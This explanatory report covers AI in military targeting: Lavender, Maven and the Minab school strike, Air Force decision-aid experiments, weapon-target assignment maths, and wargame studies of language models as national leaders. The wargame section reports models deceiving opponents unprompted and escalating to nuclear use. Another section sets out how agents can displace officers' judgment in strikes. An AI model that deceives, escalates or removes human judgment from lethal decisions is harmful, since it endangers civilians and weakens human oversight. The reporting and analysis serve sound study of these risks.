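The fullest public account of such a pipeline applied to people is Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a system of that name used in Israel's war in Gaza. They said that it gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It had learned the characteristics of known members from surveillance data and searched for them in everyone else.

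According to this account, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. The officers said the total depended on where they set the threshold for membership. A source who had worked with the team that trained the system objected that the training examples labelled "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers. The officers also said the army approved wide use of the system after a manual check of several hundred names found it right about 90 per cent of the time. At that rate, about 3,700 of 37,000 people would have been marked wrongly. Some officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

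The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine had produced 100 in a day during the fighting of 2021. Abraham's earlier investigation, *'A mass assassination factory'* (2023), quoted intelligence sources who said their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

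The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine every target independently. It also said that a human analyst must match the Gospel's recommendation with their own identification. *The Guardian*, in *IDF colonel discusses 'data science magic powder' for locating terrorists* (2024), found a talk from February 2023 that is hard to reconcile with the denial. In the talk, an officer from the army's signals intelligence unit explained how his team started from known members of a group, looked for people with similar features, ranked the results and chose a threshold. He did not name Lavender, and he said that people made the decisions.

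Later reporting supported parts of the account. *The New York Times*, in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024), found that an order of 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, close to the figure Abraham's sources had given for junior militants. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said they were lawful. The Associated Press, in *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war, concerns arise about tech's role in who lives and who dies* (2025), spoke to an Israeli intelligence officer who had caught a different kind of mistake, in which a spreadsheet titled "finals" was kept in people's files as evidence against them when it was actually a list of students sitting exams. No outsider has tested Lavender, so its 90 per cent accuracy figure still rests on the recollections of a few users and on the army's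 own view of who counted as a militant.

### The Maven Smart System

The American counterpart is Maven, which the software company Palantir builds. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 by using AI to find objects in drone video. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a British defence institute, describes the current system as a platform that other suppliers' models plug into. Maven runs on Amazon's cloud servers and brings many data sources together on one screen.

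*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that Maven has more than 150 data inputs, including satellite images and other surveillance. According to RUSI, some of Maven's tools fuse the data, find and classify objects and people, and track them. Others draft and rank courses of action, match targets with weapons, estimate the harm to bystanders and assess the damage afterwards. Maven therefore extends beyond analysis into the choice of action, and its level of automation varies between tools.

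Its main users are headquarters staff, including those of the regional commands. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that an Army corps used the system to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. These figures don't show whether the smaller team made more or fewer mistakes.

### The 2026 campaign against Iran

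The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces used Maven on a larger scale than in any earlier war. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the Middle East, reported about 6,000 targets in the first 13 days (*Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days*, 2026), more than 11,000 by 28 March (*Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days*, 2026), and more than 13,000 by 6 April (*Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet*, 2026). Excluding the opening day, the average over these three periods fell from roughly 420 targets a day to 310 and then to 220.

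The rate of firing was one target every 86 seconds, or 1,000 in 24 hours, but staff had drawn up the first day's list before the war began. According to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026), General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic, meaning that forces engaged them in real time. There may have been more time for the other 9,000 or so, but these figures don't show how much of it people spent on checking.

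Officials have described AI's role in general terms. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said on 11 March that AI tools sifted data in seconds and shortened some processes from days to seconds. He said humans would always decide what to shoot and when. DefenseScoop noted that he named no systems. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for the command, told Bloomberg that AI initially screened incoming data, which freed analysts to verify it. Jewish World Review reprinted the story as *war games*. Cooper said at a Pentagon briefing in April that humans were "always in the loop", according to *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026).

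That label covers very different amounts of checking, and the initial screening determines what an analyst can verify. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* cites a *Washington Post* report that Maven generated and prioritised targets, a larger role than Hawkins described.

In CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, retired admiral Mark Montgomery estimated that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them, with AI doing analysis that used to take days. Central Command's own count averages 460 struck a day over the first 13 days, so either the military struck a little under half of the targets it processed or Montgomery's thousand was a round figure.

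News reports said that Claude, Anthropic's large language model, was also used, even though the Pentagon had ordered its removal within six months because of a dispute over limits on its use. A source familiar with the work told CBS News that Claude mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, and that people still ran the targeting. Lorber (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI-First Doctrine and Its Implications for Modern Warfare*, cites American media for a broader role that included identifying targets and simulating operations. The Pentagon has confirmed neither account. Even in the narrower role, Claude would have some influence over targets, because an analyst who reads a report's summary may never learn of a doubt it left out.

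The number of targets struck has been a poor guide to the result of the war. By July, according to officials cited by Axios, Cooper was telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and few tankers would risk the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told him that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. A shrinking list also creates a problem for the analysis, because staff who still want targets after striking the obvious sites are searching among objects that are less and less likely to be military.

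### The school in Minab

One target on the first day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, beside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. There is no final count. O'Connor gives 156 dead, while Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports that Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 teachers.

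Commercial satellite images suggest that the walls and entrances separating the building from the compound were finished by 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Any American record that still listed the site as a military facility in 2026 had therefore been wrong for years.

The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. But Human Rights Watch's *Iran* cites a *New York Times* report of 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and blamed outdated targeting data. In September a fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council also found the United States responsible. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission judged that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or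 damage from an attack next door.

The mission found that the United States had failed to update its databases and to confirm that the building was military. It called this reckless, and considered the strike indiscriminate and therefore a war crime. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* explains that the standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe". The mission is not a court. The White House dismissed the report, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

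Only anonymous sources have described how the school got onto the list. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation told Bloomberg that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019. The analyst logged them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database, which kept its old entry. Staff loaded that entry into Maven with others, and the school appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take staff hours, and Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times.

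News reports give two versions of what happened next. Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, and that it was unclear why. CNN's sources, whom Aydogan cites, said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did have alerts for data that needed re-verifying, but that commanders in a hurry set them aside. One source called the intelligence "obviously old info". Analysts had updated records of mobile and more dangerous targets first and left many fixed sites for later.

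In the first version, people relied on a warning that did not exist, so a better warning would help. In the second, officers overrode a warning because they lacked the time or willingness to act on it. The two versions can both be true if the alerts belonged to a different program from Maven, or if different officers saw different screens.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had also cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials who described this to Bloomberg were unsure whether a review would have caught the mistake, but it would at least have included a map of the civilian surroundings.

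The New Indian Express points out that no published evidence shows an AI system chose the school on its own. RUSI calls the strike a human error caused by faulty historical data, and says commanders, analysts and technicians must answer for it. That assigns blame fairly but is less helpful in explaining the cause, because the people who let the record go out of date and the software that used it to rank the site both contributed. Nobody has published the score Maven gave the school or the reasons for it.

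An older case suggests that the same error can happen without AI. In May 1999 American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, believing it was a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the databases meant to catch such mistakes did not hold the embassy's current address, and that an officer's doubts about the target had not stopped the strike. The case closely resembles that of the 2019 analyst in Minab. But the CIA had nominated one target in that war, whereas in 2026 Central Command struck more than 1,000 in a day, using records that were in many cases over ten years old.

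Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up these errors, and a force that never assesses the results cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them.

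The Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Since the strike, however, it has added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies. It can compare a record only with information that reaches Maven, and the analyst's 2019 note was stored in a system that was not connected even to the main database.

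## What changes when AI recommends or chooses the course of action?

Choosing an action means deciding whether to attack, what to attack first and which weapon to use. Faster sensing and analysis give people more of these choices to make. Suppose analysts send an officer 10 proposed targets an hour and the officer spends 4 minutes on each, or 40 minutes of every hour. If new software raises the number to 30 an hour, the officer gets 120 minutes of work every hour, and after four hours 60 targets are waiting.

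Once a force has automated one step, the manual step after it looks like the cause of the delay, and the force wants to automate that too. This pressure is called automation momentum. In this example, the force could instead deal with the queue by adding a second officer, having analysts propose fewer targets, or letting some targets wait. Fixed targets such as bridges can often wait a day, and most targets in the Iran campaign were not ones that American forces engaged in real time.

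An attack can arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. A missile flying at 900 metres a second reaches a ship 20 seconds after the ship detects it 18 kilometres away. If an interceptor needs 8 seconds to reach the missile, the officer has at most 12 seconds to decide, which is too short if checking the sensor data takes 15. The officer can still decide beforehand whether to switch the defence on and what it may fire at.

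Armed forces also cite competition as a reason to use AI. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the side with the faster decision cycle as able to "lap" the slower one. The advantage of speed depends on how many of the faster choices are right. If an officer makes 6 choices an hour, 90 per cent of them right, and software makes 60, 70 per cent of them right, the software makes 36.6 more right choices an hour and 17.4 more wrong ones. It is worth using only if one wrong choice does less harm than about two right ones do good. A navy shooting at cheap drones over open sea might accept that trade-off, but it would be hard to defend for strikes in a city.

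### Matching weapons to targets

Software can choose which weapon to send at which target by solving what engineers call the weapon-target assignment problem. Each target *i* has a value *V*ᵢ, and weapon *j* has a chance *p*ᵢⱼ of destroying it. The variable *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon *j* goes to target *i* and 0 if it does not, and each weapon can go to only one target. The software looks for the plan that minimises

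Σᵢ *V*ᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)^*x*ᵢⱼ

The product is the chance that target *i* survives all the weapons sent at it, assuming they hit or miss independently. Multiplying this chance by the target's value and adding the results for all targets gives the total value expected to survive the attack.

For example, two targets might be worth 10 and 6. Weapon A has a 0.8 chance of destroying target 1 and a 0.5 chance of destroying target 2. Weapon B's chances are 0.7 and 0.6. There are four plans that use both weapons.

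| Plan | Expected surviving value, target 1 worth 10 | Expected surviving value, target 1 worth 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A to target 1, B to target 2 | 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.4 = **4.4** | 40 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.4 = 10.4 |
| B to target 1, A to target 2 | 10 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.5 = 6.0 | 40 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.5 = 15.0 |
| Both to target 1 | 10 × 0.2 × 0.3 + 6 = 6.6 | 40 × 0.2 × 0.3 + 6 = **8.4** |
| Both to target 2 | 10 + 6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 11.2 | 40 + 6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 41.2 |

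With the first set of values, the best plan attacks both targets. If the value of target 1 is raised to 40, the best plan sends both weapons there and leaves target 2 alone, although nothing on the battlefield has changed. The plan switches when target 1's value reaches about 25.7. Whoever sets the values makes part of the decision, as does whoever sets the weight on civilian deaths in a target score. An officer who sees only the finished plan can't tell whether target 1 was valued at 26 or 60.

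The formula also has no penalty for using a weapon. Sending another weapon never increases the surviving value, so the best plan never holds one back unless somebody adds a penalty. In the first plan, weapon B reduces the surviving value by 3.6. If a planner values keeping B for tomorrow at 4, the software should hold it. Harm to civilians also needs a separate entry, either as a penalty or as a limit that no plan may exceed.

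Two weapons and two targets give four possible plans, but 20 weapons and 20 targets give 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶. A computer checking a billion plans a second would need more than three billion years. Programs for large problems therefore often use shortcuts, which can miss the best plan. One simple shortcut makes the assignment that removes the most expected target value, then repeats with the remaining weapons. Suppose two targets are each worth 10. Weapon A has a 0.9 chance of destroying target 1 and a 0.8 chance of destroying target 2, while weapon B's chances are 0.8 and 0.1. The shortcut sends A to target 1 and then B to target 2, leaving an expected surviving value of 10. Sending A to target 2 and B to target 1 would leave only 4.

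### The US Air Force's experiments

The US Air Force has tested software for such choices in experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, and each DASH in 2025 covered one small part of the process. Programmers from several companies and the Air Force spend two weeks in Las Vegas writing tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The battle managers work through a simulated battle without the tools and then with them.

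The first experiment, in April 2025, covered which actions against an object are "possible, permissible, and desirable", according to the official account published by Joint Base San Antonio. What is permissible is partly a legal question, so the software's task already went beyond calculation. In the Air Force's initial analysis, reported by Breaking Defense, a mixed American and Canadian staff decided seven times faster with the tools and found three times as many valid solutions. Machine errors were on a par with human ones. The staff did the run with AI second, on a similar scenario, so practice could explain part of the gain.

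The second experiment, in July 2025, was about choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. Reports differ on how much faster the software was than staff. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude says that staff produced three options in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. That is 120 times faster for the whole set and 400 times faster per option. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team behind the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the software was sixteen times faster. The published accounts don't explain the difference.

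These figures measure only how quickly the software makes recommendations, which a crew then has to check. If an officer needs one minute per option, checking all ten takes 600 seconds. The whole process then takes about 608 seconds instead of 960, so it is only 1.6 times faster rather than 120. If the officer checks only the top option, the process takes 68 seconds and is about 14 times faster, but the other nine are rejected on the software's ranking alone.

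The checks matter because, according to the general, not all of the options were viable and the faults were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example, in which the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. In the assignment problem, this mistake would be a wrong hit chance, which can lead the program to recommend the wrong plan even if it solves the problem perfectly. If weapon A has such a sensor and a cloud over target 1 reduces its hit chance there from 0.8 to 0.1, the plan that seemed to leave 4.4 actually leaves 11.4. Swapping the two weapons would leave 6.

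The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives a more positive account, reporting that the software was about as accurate as people after only two weeks of development. One team's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, and the Air Force estimated that a single correction would have raised this above 90 per cent. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At 70 per cent validity, 90 of every 300 would be faulty. Nobody can read 300 options during a battle, so the software also has to rank them.

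In the third experiment, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel and seven software teams had to produce whole courses of action. The problems included protecting a disabled Navy ship and moving aircraft whose base had been damaged. Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best tool reached 97 per cent. The account also says the software was up to 90 per cent faster, which would mean nearly two minutes, so its figures don't quite agree.

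The 97 per cent was the best tool's score, and choosing the best tool after the test raises that figure. If seven equally good tools each had an 80 per cent chance of producing a valid plan, and each produced 30 plans, the highest score would be about 90 per cent on average. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund adds that the company behind the best tool had prepared all the data for it, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance. The people had about 20 pages of unfamiliar material to read, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress and took them outside their normal training. One of them had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Staff also added the weather by hand because the simulation couldn't fully include it, so it is unclear whether the tools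 had overcome the cloud problem.

The result still matters because software retained details that tired people forgot, which should help in a real headquarters too. But it doesn't show that software plans twice as well as experienced staff working on familiar problems with their own data. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

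DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes how the Air Force linked three programs from different companies in May 2026. One identified and categorised objects, another matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and the last generated courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could do five or six in that time with the tools. Analysis of the data was still under way. Errors also compound along the chain. If each program is right 90 per cent of the time and none corrects the one before, the whole chain is right 0.9³, or 73 per cent, of the time.

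In the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, Henley describes a further experiment in July, in which teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action. Henley also describes plans to move validated tools to classified networks, where they would be used in a real fight. The article gives no speed or error figures.

### How language models and agents plan

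A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next fragment. A staff officer can give it the commander's order, a list of available units and a request for three plans, and it will write them and, if asked, rank them. But the ranking is also predicted text, and the model may not have calculated any hit probabilities to produce it.

Programmers can let the model calculate by giving it tools, such as a map search, a database of sightings or a solver for the assignment problem. The model writes a request that names a tool and supplies the inputs. An ordinary program runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which writes the next request or stops. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes AI agents that work this way. They break a goal into smaller tasks, act, check the result and repeat, and keep a memory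 of earlier steps.

Suppose a commander types "stop the launcher firing tonight, and protect the port". An agent might search for recent sightings, find two that conflict, and send a drone to look again. It might then give the solver two targets, the launcher and a radar that guides missiles towards the port. The agent must also assign each target a value, with only the word "protect" to go on. If it values the radar at 40 instead of 10, the solver may assign both weapons to the radar and leave the launcher alone. The solver's arithmetic is easy to check, but the agent made the decision when it turned "protect" into a number.

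This kind of translation also makes agents attractive. Davidovic gives the example of a commander who says during an operation that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks. Programmers had to anticipate such a goal and write it into older software. An agent could search camera images, radio transcripts and patrol reports for relevant information. It could also infer that a radar reading of 45 miles an hour and a camera reading of 38 probably belong to the same vehicle, without a matching rule for that pair of sensors.

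According to Davidovic, the US military's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later, a Pentagon innovation office offered a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct many autonomous vehicles in plain language. She acknowledges that it is unclear how far such projects have progressed, and that no public evidence shows that a language-model agent is central to Lattice, Anduril's battle-management platform.

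*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticism of one kind of military AI may not apply to another, and the same is true of planning software. Decision-support systems have existed since the 1970s, and the early ones relied on decision trees that people wrote by hand. A solver with fixed inputs and a fixed method can give the same plan every time, so an officer can change one value and see how the plan changes. An AI agent that uses the solver may choose different inputs from one day to the next, because its memory has changed or because it generates text partly at random. Testing the solver therefore reveals little about the agent.

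### Language models as leaders in a crisis

A language model could also advise a government on whether to escalate, where a bad recommendation may do far more harm than a mismatched weapon. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues studied this by running war games in which models played the leaders of invented nations. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated, and some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Those models are long out of date, but the questions the study raised led to later experiments.

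Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. The possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only descriptions of them, without numbers ranking their severity. Occasionally the game simulated an accident by replacing an action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew.

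The models crossed the nuclear threshold and, in rare cases, launched strategic nuclear attacks. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even when losing badly, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. Claude won all of its games against the other models without a time limit and a third with one, while GPT-5.2 went from no wins to 75 per cent. Payne interprets this to mean that GPT-5.2 seems passive until a deadline brings defeat close. The numbers are small, since GPT-5.2's overall record of six wins and six losses implies that it played the other models only four times without a deadline and eight times with one. The deadlines also belonged to particular scenarios, such as a contest over resources, so the time limit may not have caused the whole change.

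Payne also reports that the models attempted deception without being told to. But the game made it obvious that bluffing was possible, because players had to submit a public signal and a private action separately, then explain any gap between forecast and action. Every game also ended with a winner, which may have given the models less reason to settle than a real government has.

Jensen and colleagues, a team from CSIS and the company Scale AI, used a simpler method that allowed far more repetition. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 questions by changing the country the model advised and adding sentences about the danger. Eight models answered each question five times, with the options in random order, giving 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios,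 a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force.

The share of escalation answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers, but also chose no escalation most often, in 58 per cent, so a single score for aggressiveness would hide part of its behaviour. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That could be a bias or a reasonable judgment about a weaker state's position, and the researchers say they can't tell which from their design.

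The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. A model that gave its most common answer 85 per cent of the time on every question would give five matching answers on about 44 per cent of them. An officer who asks once sees one confident recommendation and no sign that another run might produce a different one. Asking several times would reveal this inconsistency, although a model that always gives the same answer can still be wrong.

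Payne's models went to nuclear weapons more readily than these percentages might suggest. One likely reason is that his game let each side react to the other over many turns, so a threat could lead to a counter-threat and then a strike. In the benchmark, a model makes only one recommendation. The benchmark is better for measuring how consistent a model is and how much the wording matters, while the game is better for showing where a series of moves can lead.

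Both kinds of simulation can reveal a tendency, such as a reluctance ever to back down, that is worth checking before a headquarters uses a model. They can't give the probability that a real crisis would end in nuclear war, because a president has other advisers and these experiments didn't measure whether a person would follow the model's advice. Few studies compare models with people. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. A model that recommends a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 23 per cent of answers is hard to judge without knowing how often experts would do so in the same scenarios.

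### Does approval by a person keep the decision human?

Air Force officers who lead the DASH experiments say that people will still make the final decisions. Davidovic argues that this is not enough with language-model agents, even if armed forces keep to it. She starts from the modest standard that human judgment must be part of the explanation for an attack. If someone asks why target X was hit and not target Y, the answer must include a person's reasoning.

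For most strikes, she says, the answer is in the information used to pick out X. The agent then takes over initiative from people, because it decides which sensor to use next, when the evidence is sufficient and when to ask a person. It also takes over interpretation, because it decides what the order means and what the reports show together. By the time an officer approves the strike, the agent has determined most of what explains it. She concludes that agents which fuse data or manage a battle where lives are at stake can't meet the standard of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" now under negotiation at the United Nations.

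Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police left out his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but what the police chose to include explains the error. The comparison still has force even though commanders have always depended on what their staff put in front of them, and no one says that a general who relies on an intelligence officer has stopped exercising judgment. A staff officer who leaves something out can give reasons and answer for it, whereas the explanation for an agent's omission lies in a program's text and memory.

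The line between agents and older software is less clear. An ordinary detector also discards objects that score below its threshold, and nobody sees them. Davidovic answers that people at least chose that threshold, while an agent can change its own standard of evidence as it goes. For example, if an agent remembers that shade altered a vehicle's colour last time, it may accept lower confidence today. That difference is real but one of degree. Her argument should therefore worry users of the older systems too, and it has less force against an agent that only retrieves documents.

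She doubts that a person could supervise the agent as it works, because it handles too much material too quickly. To illustrate, suppose an agent reads 50 reports and shows the officer five, and the only report that casts doubt on the target is among the 45 it left out. If the officer has time to read five of the 45 at random, the chance of finding that report is 5 in 45, or about 11 per cent. A second agent could read them all, but then the person would be supervising the second agent and would know even less about the target.

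Davidovic's claim that the problem probably can't be mitigated is the weakest step in her argument. She says the language model would have to interpret even explicit rules that programmers write for when to consult a person. But her own recommendations include parts of the controlling software that no language model interprets. A plain program could hold back any target until an officer had opened the original image, entered the target's value and seen every report that contradicts the identification. The first two conditions need no interpretation, and with them a person would again decide whether the value is 10 or 40. The last is the hardest, because some software has to recognise a contradiction.

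Such stops slow down an agent that was bought for its speed. Davidovic expects a ban on these agents to be unrealistic, and wants armed forces to rely less on human approval as a safeguard and more on testing and on limits to how far removed human judgment may be from the outcome. Her case rests on reasoning about how agents work and on systems that may not yet be in service. An experiment could test her central claim by giving two groups of officers the same 50 reports, giving only one group an agent's selection as well, and putting a good reason not to attack in a report the agent leaves out. If both groups refused the strike equally often, the officer's approval would be a stronger safeguard than she claims.

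## When do weapons select and attack targets on their own?

Some weapons use software to pick their targets after a person launches them or switches them on, and no officer approves each attack. Armed forces have used these weapons for decades, mainly against incoming missiles and enemy radars. Reports from recent wars suggest that some drones can now pick and attack vehicles this way, but the evidence is much weaker than the headlines imply.

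### The three US categories

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the United States, defines three categories. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous system whose operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

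| Category | Who selects the missile launcher | What a person can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An officer marks this launcher | Depends on the weapon, and may be nothing |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, within limits that people set | Stop the attack |
| Autonomous without supervision | The weapon, within limits that people set | Nothing |

A weapon is autonomous if it selects its own targets. A semi-autonomous weapon may detect and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in, but a person must select the target. The classification doesn't depend on whether anyone can stop the weapon once it is in use. A missile that nobody can recall after launch is semi-autonomous if a person chose its target, while an interceptor battery that chooses its own targets is autonomous even if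 an officer can stop it.

Some missiles find their target only after launch. The directive still counts them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make the seeker likely to detect only what the operator selected when it switches on. Meeting that condition is easy with a lone warship on the open sea, but in a busy strait the same missile might detect a tanker first. Its category therefore depends partly on where and how a crew fires it.

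Mines would fit the autonomous category, but the directive excludes them, along with cyber capabilities. In June 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, so the wording may change.

### A tank formation that scatters

The directive gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as one example of a specific target group. A general class of targets, or a particular model of tank, does not count. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 legal and policy analysis, describes a case in which aerial reconnaissance spots a tank formation and, 20 minutes later, a brigade launches a swarm of drones to attack it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the directive's wording does not settle whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

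A tank moving across country at 5 metres a second covers 6 kilometres in 20 minutes. At launch, ten tanks could therefore be anywhere in a circle of about 113 square kilometres, and the circle grows while the drones fly. Suppose it also contains five other tanks of the same model, some of them captured and now driven by the brigade's own side. If the drones recognise the model but can't tell one tank from another, about a third of their attacks will hit tanks that nobody selected. In effect the commander has approved attacks on any tank of that model within an area, which the directive doesn't count as a specific target group, so the drones are selecting targets themselves.

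The answer changes if a reconnaissance drone has kept every tank in view since the sighting. Each of the ten can then be traced back to the formation, and the swarm can leave the other five alone. The approval also depended on who was near the tanks, which is a reason for limiting it strictly even though an enemy could then defeat many approved attacks by scattering. A column on an open road and a single tank between two farmhouses need separate estimates of civilian harm, and tracking the tank doesn't provide the second estimate.

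Just Security says that hunting the scattered tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and that it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible for an unlawful one. The directive gives designers a partial solution by requiring a weapon to stop or get new input from an operator if it can't finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. This helps only if somebody set a tight limit before launch, such as 2 kilometres from the sighting and 10 minutes of flight.

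### Missile defence and the Harpy

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system, in service since 1984, is an early example of a weapon that can fire automatically. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, a ground radar detects and identifies an approaching object, and a computer station manages the launch. The missile flies towards a calculated interception point, receives corrections by radio, and tracks the target with its own radar in the final stage of flight. In semi-automatic mode (level 5 on the ten-level scale), the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode (level 6), it fires unless an operator stops it.

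Which mode is safer depends on how many of the objects that the computer labels as missiles are friendly aircraft. Suppose it labels 100 objects as missiles, of which 97 are missiles and three are friendly aircraft. The operator corrects every error when paying attention, but misses 20 of every 100 decisions. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if the operator approves, so these lapses let through an average of about 19 missiles. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator stops it, so it shoots down an average of 0.6 friendly aircraft. If there are instead three missiles and 97 friendly aircraft, semi-automatic mode lets through an average of 0.6 missiles, and automatic mode shoots down about 19 aircraft.

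Patriot's automatic mode came from a setting much like the first. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, reports that one of the contractor's engineers told him the logic for automatic firing came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to meet the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could tolerate a great deal of risk. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where aircraft also fly and the computer has many more chances to mistake one object for another.

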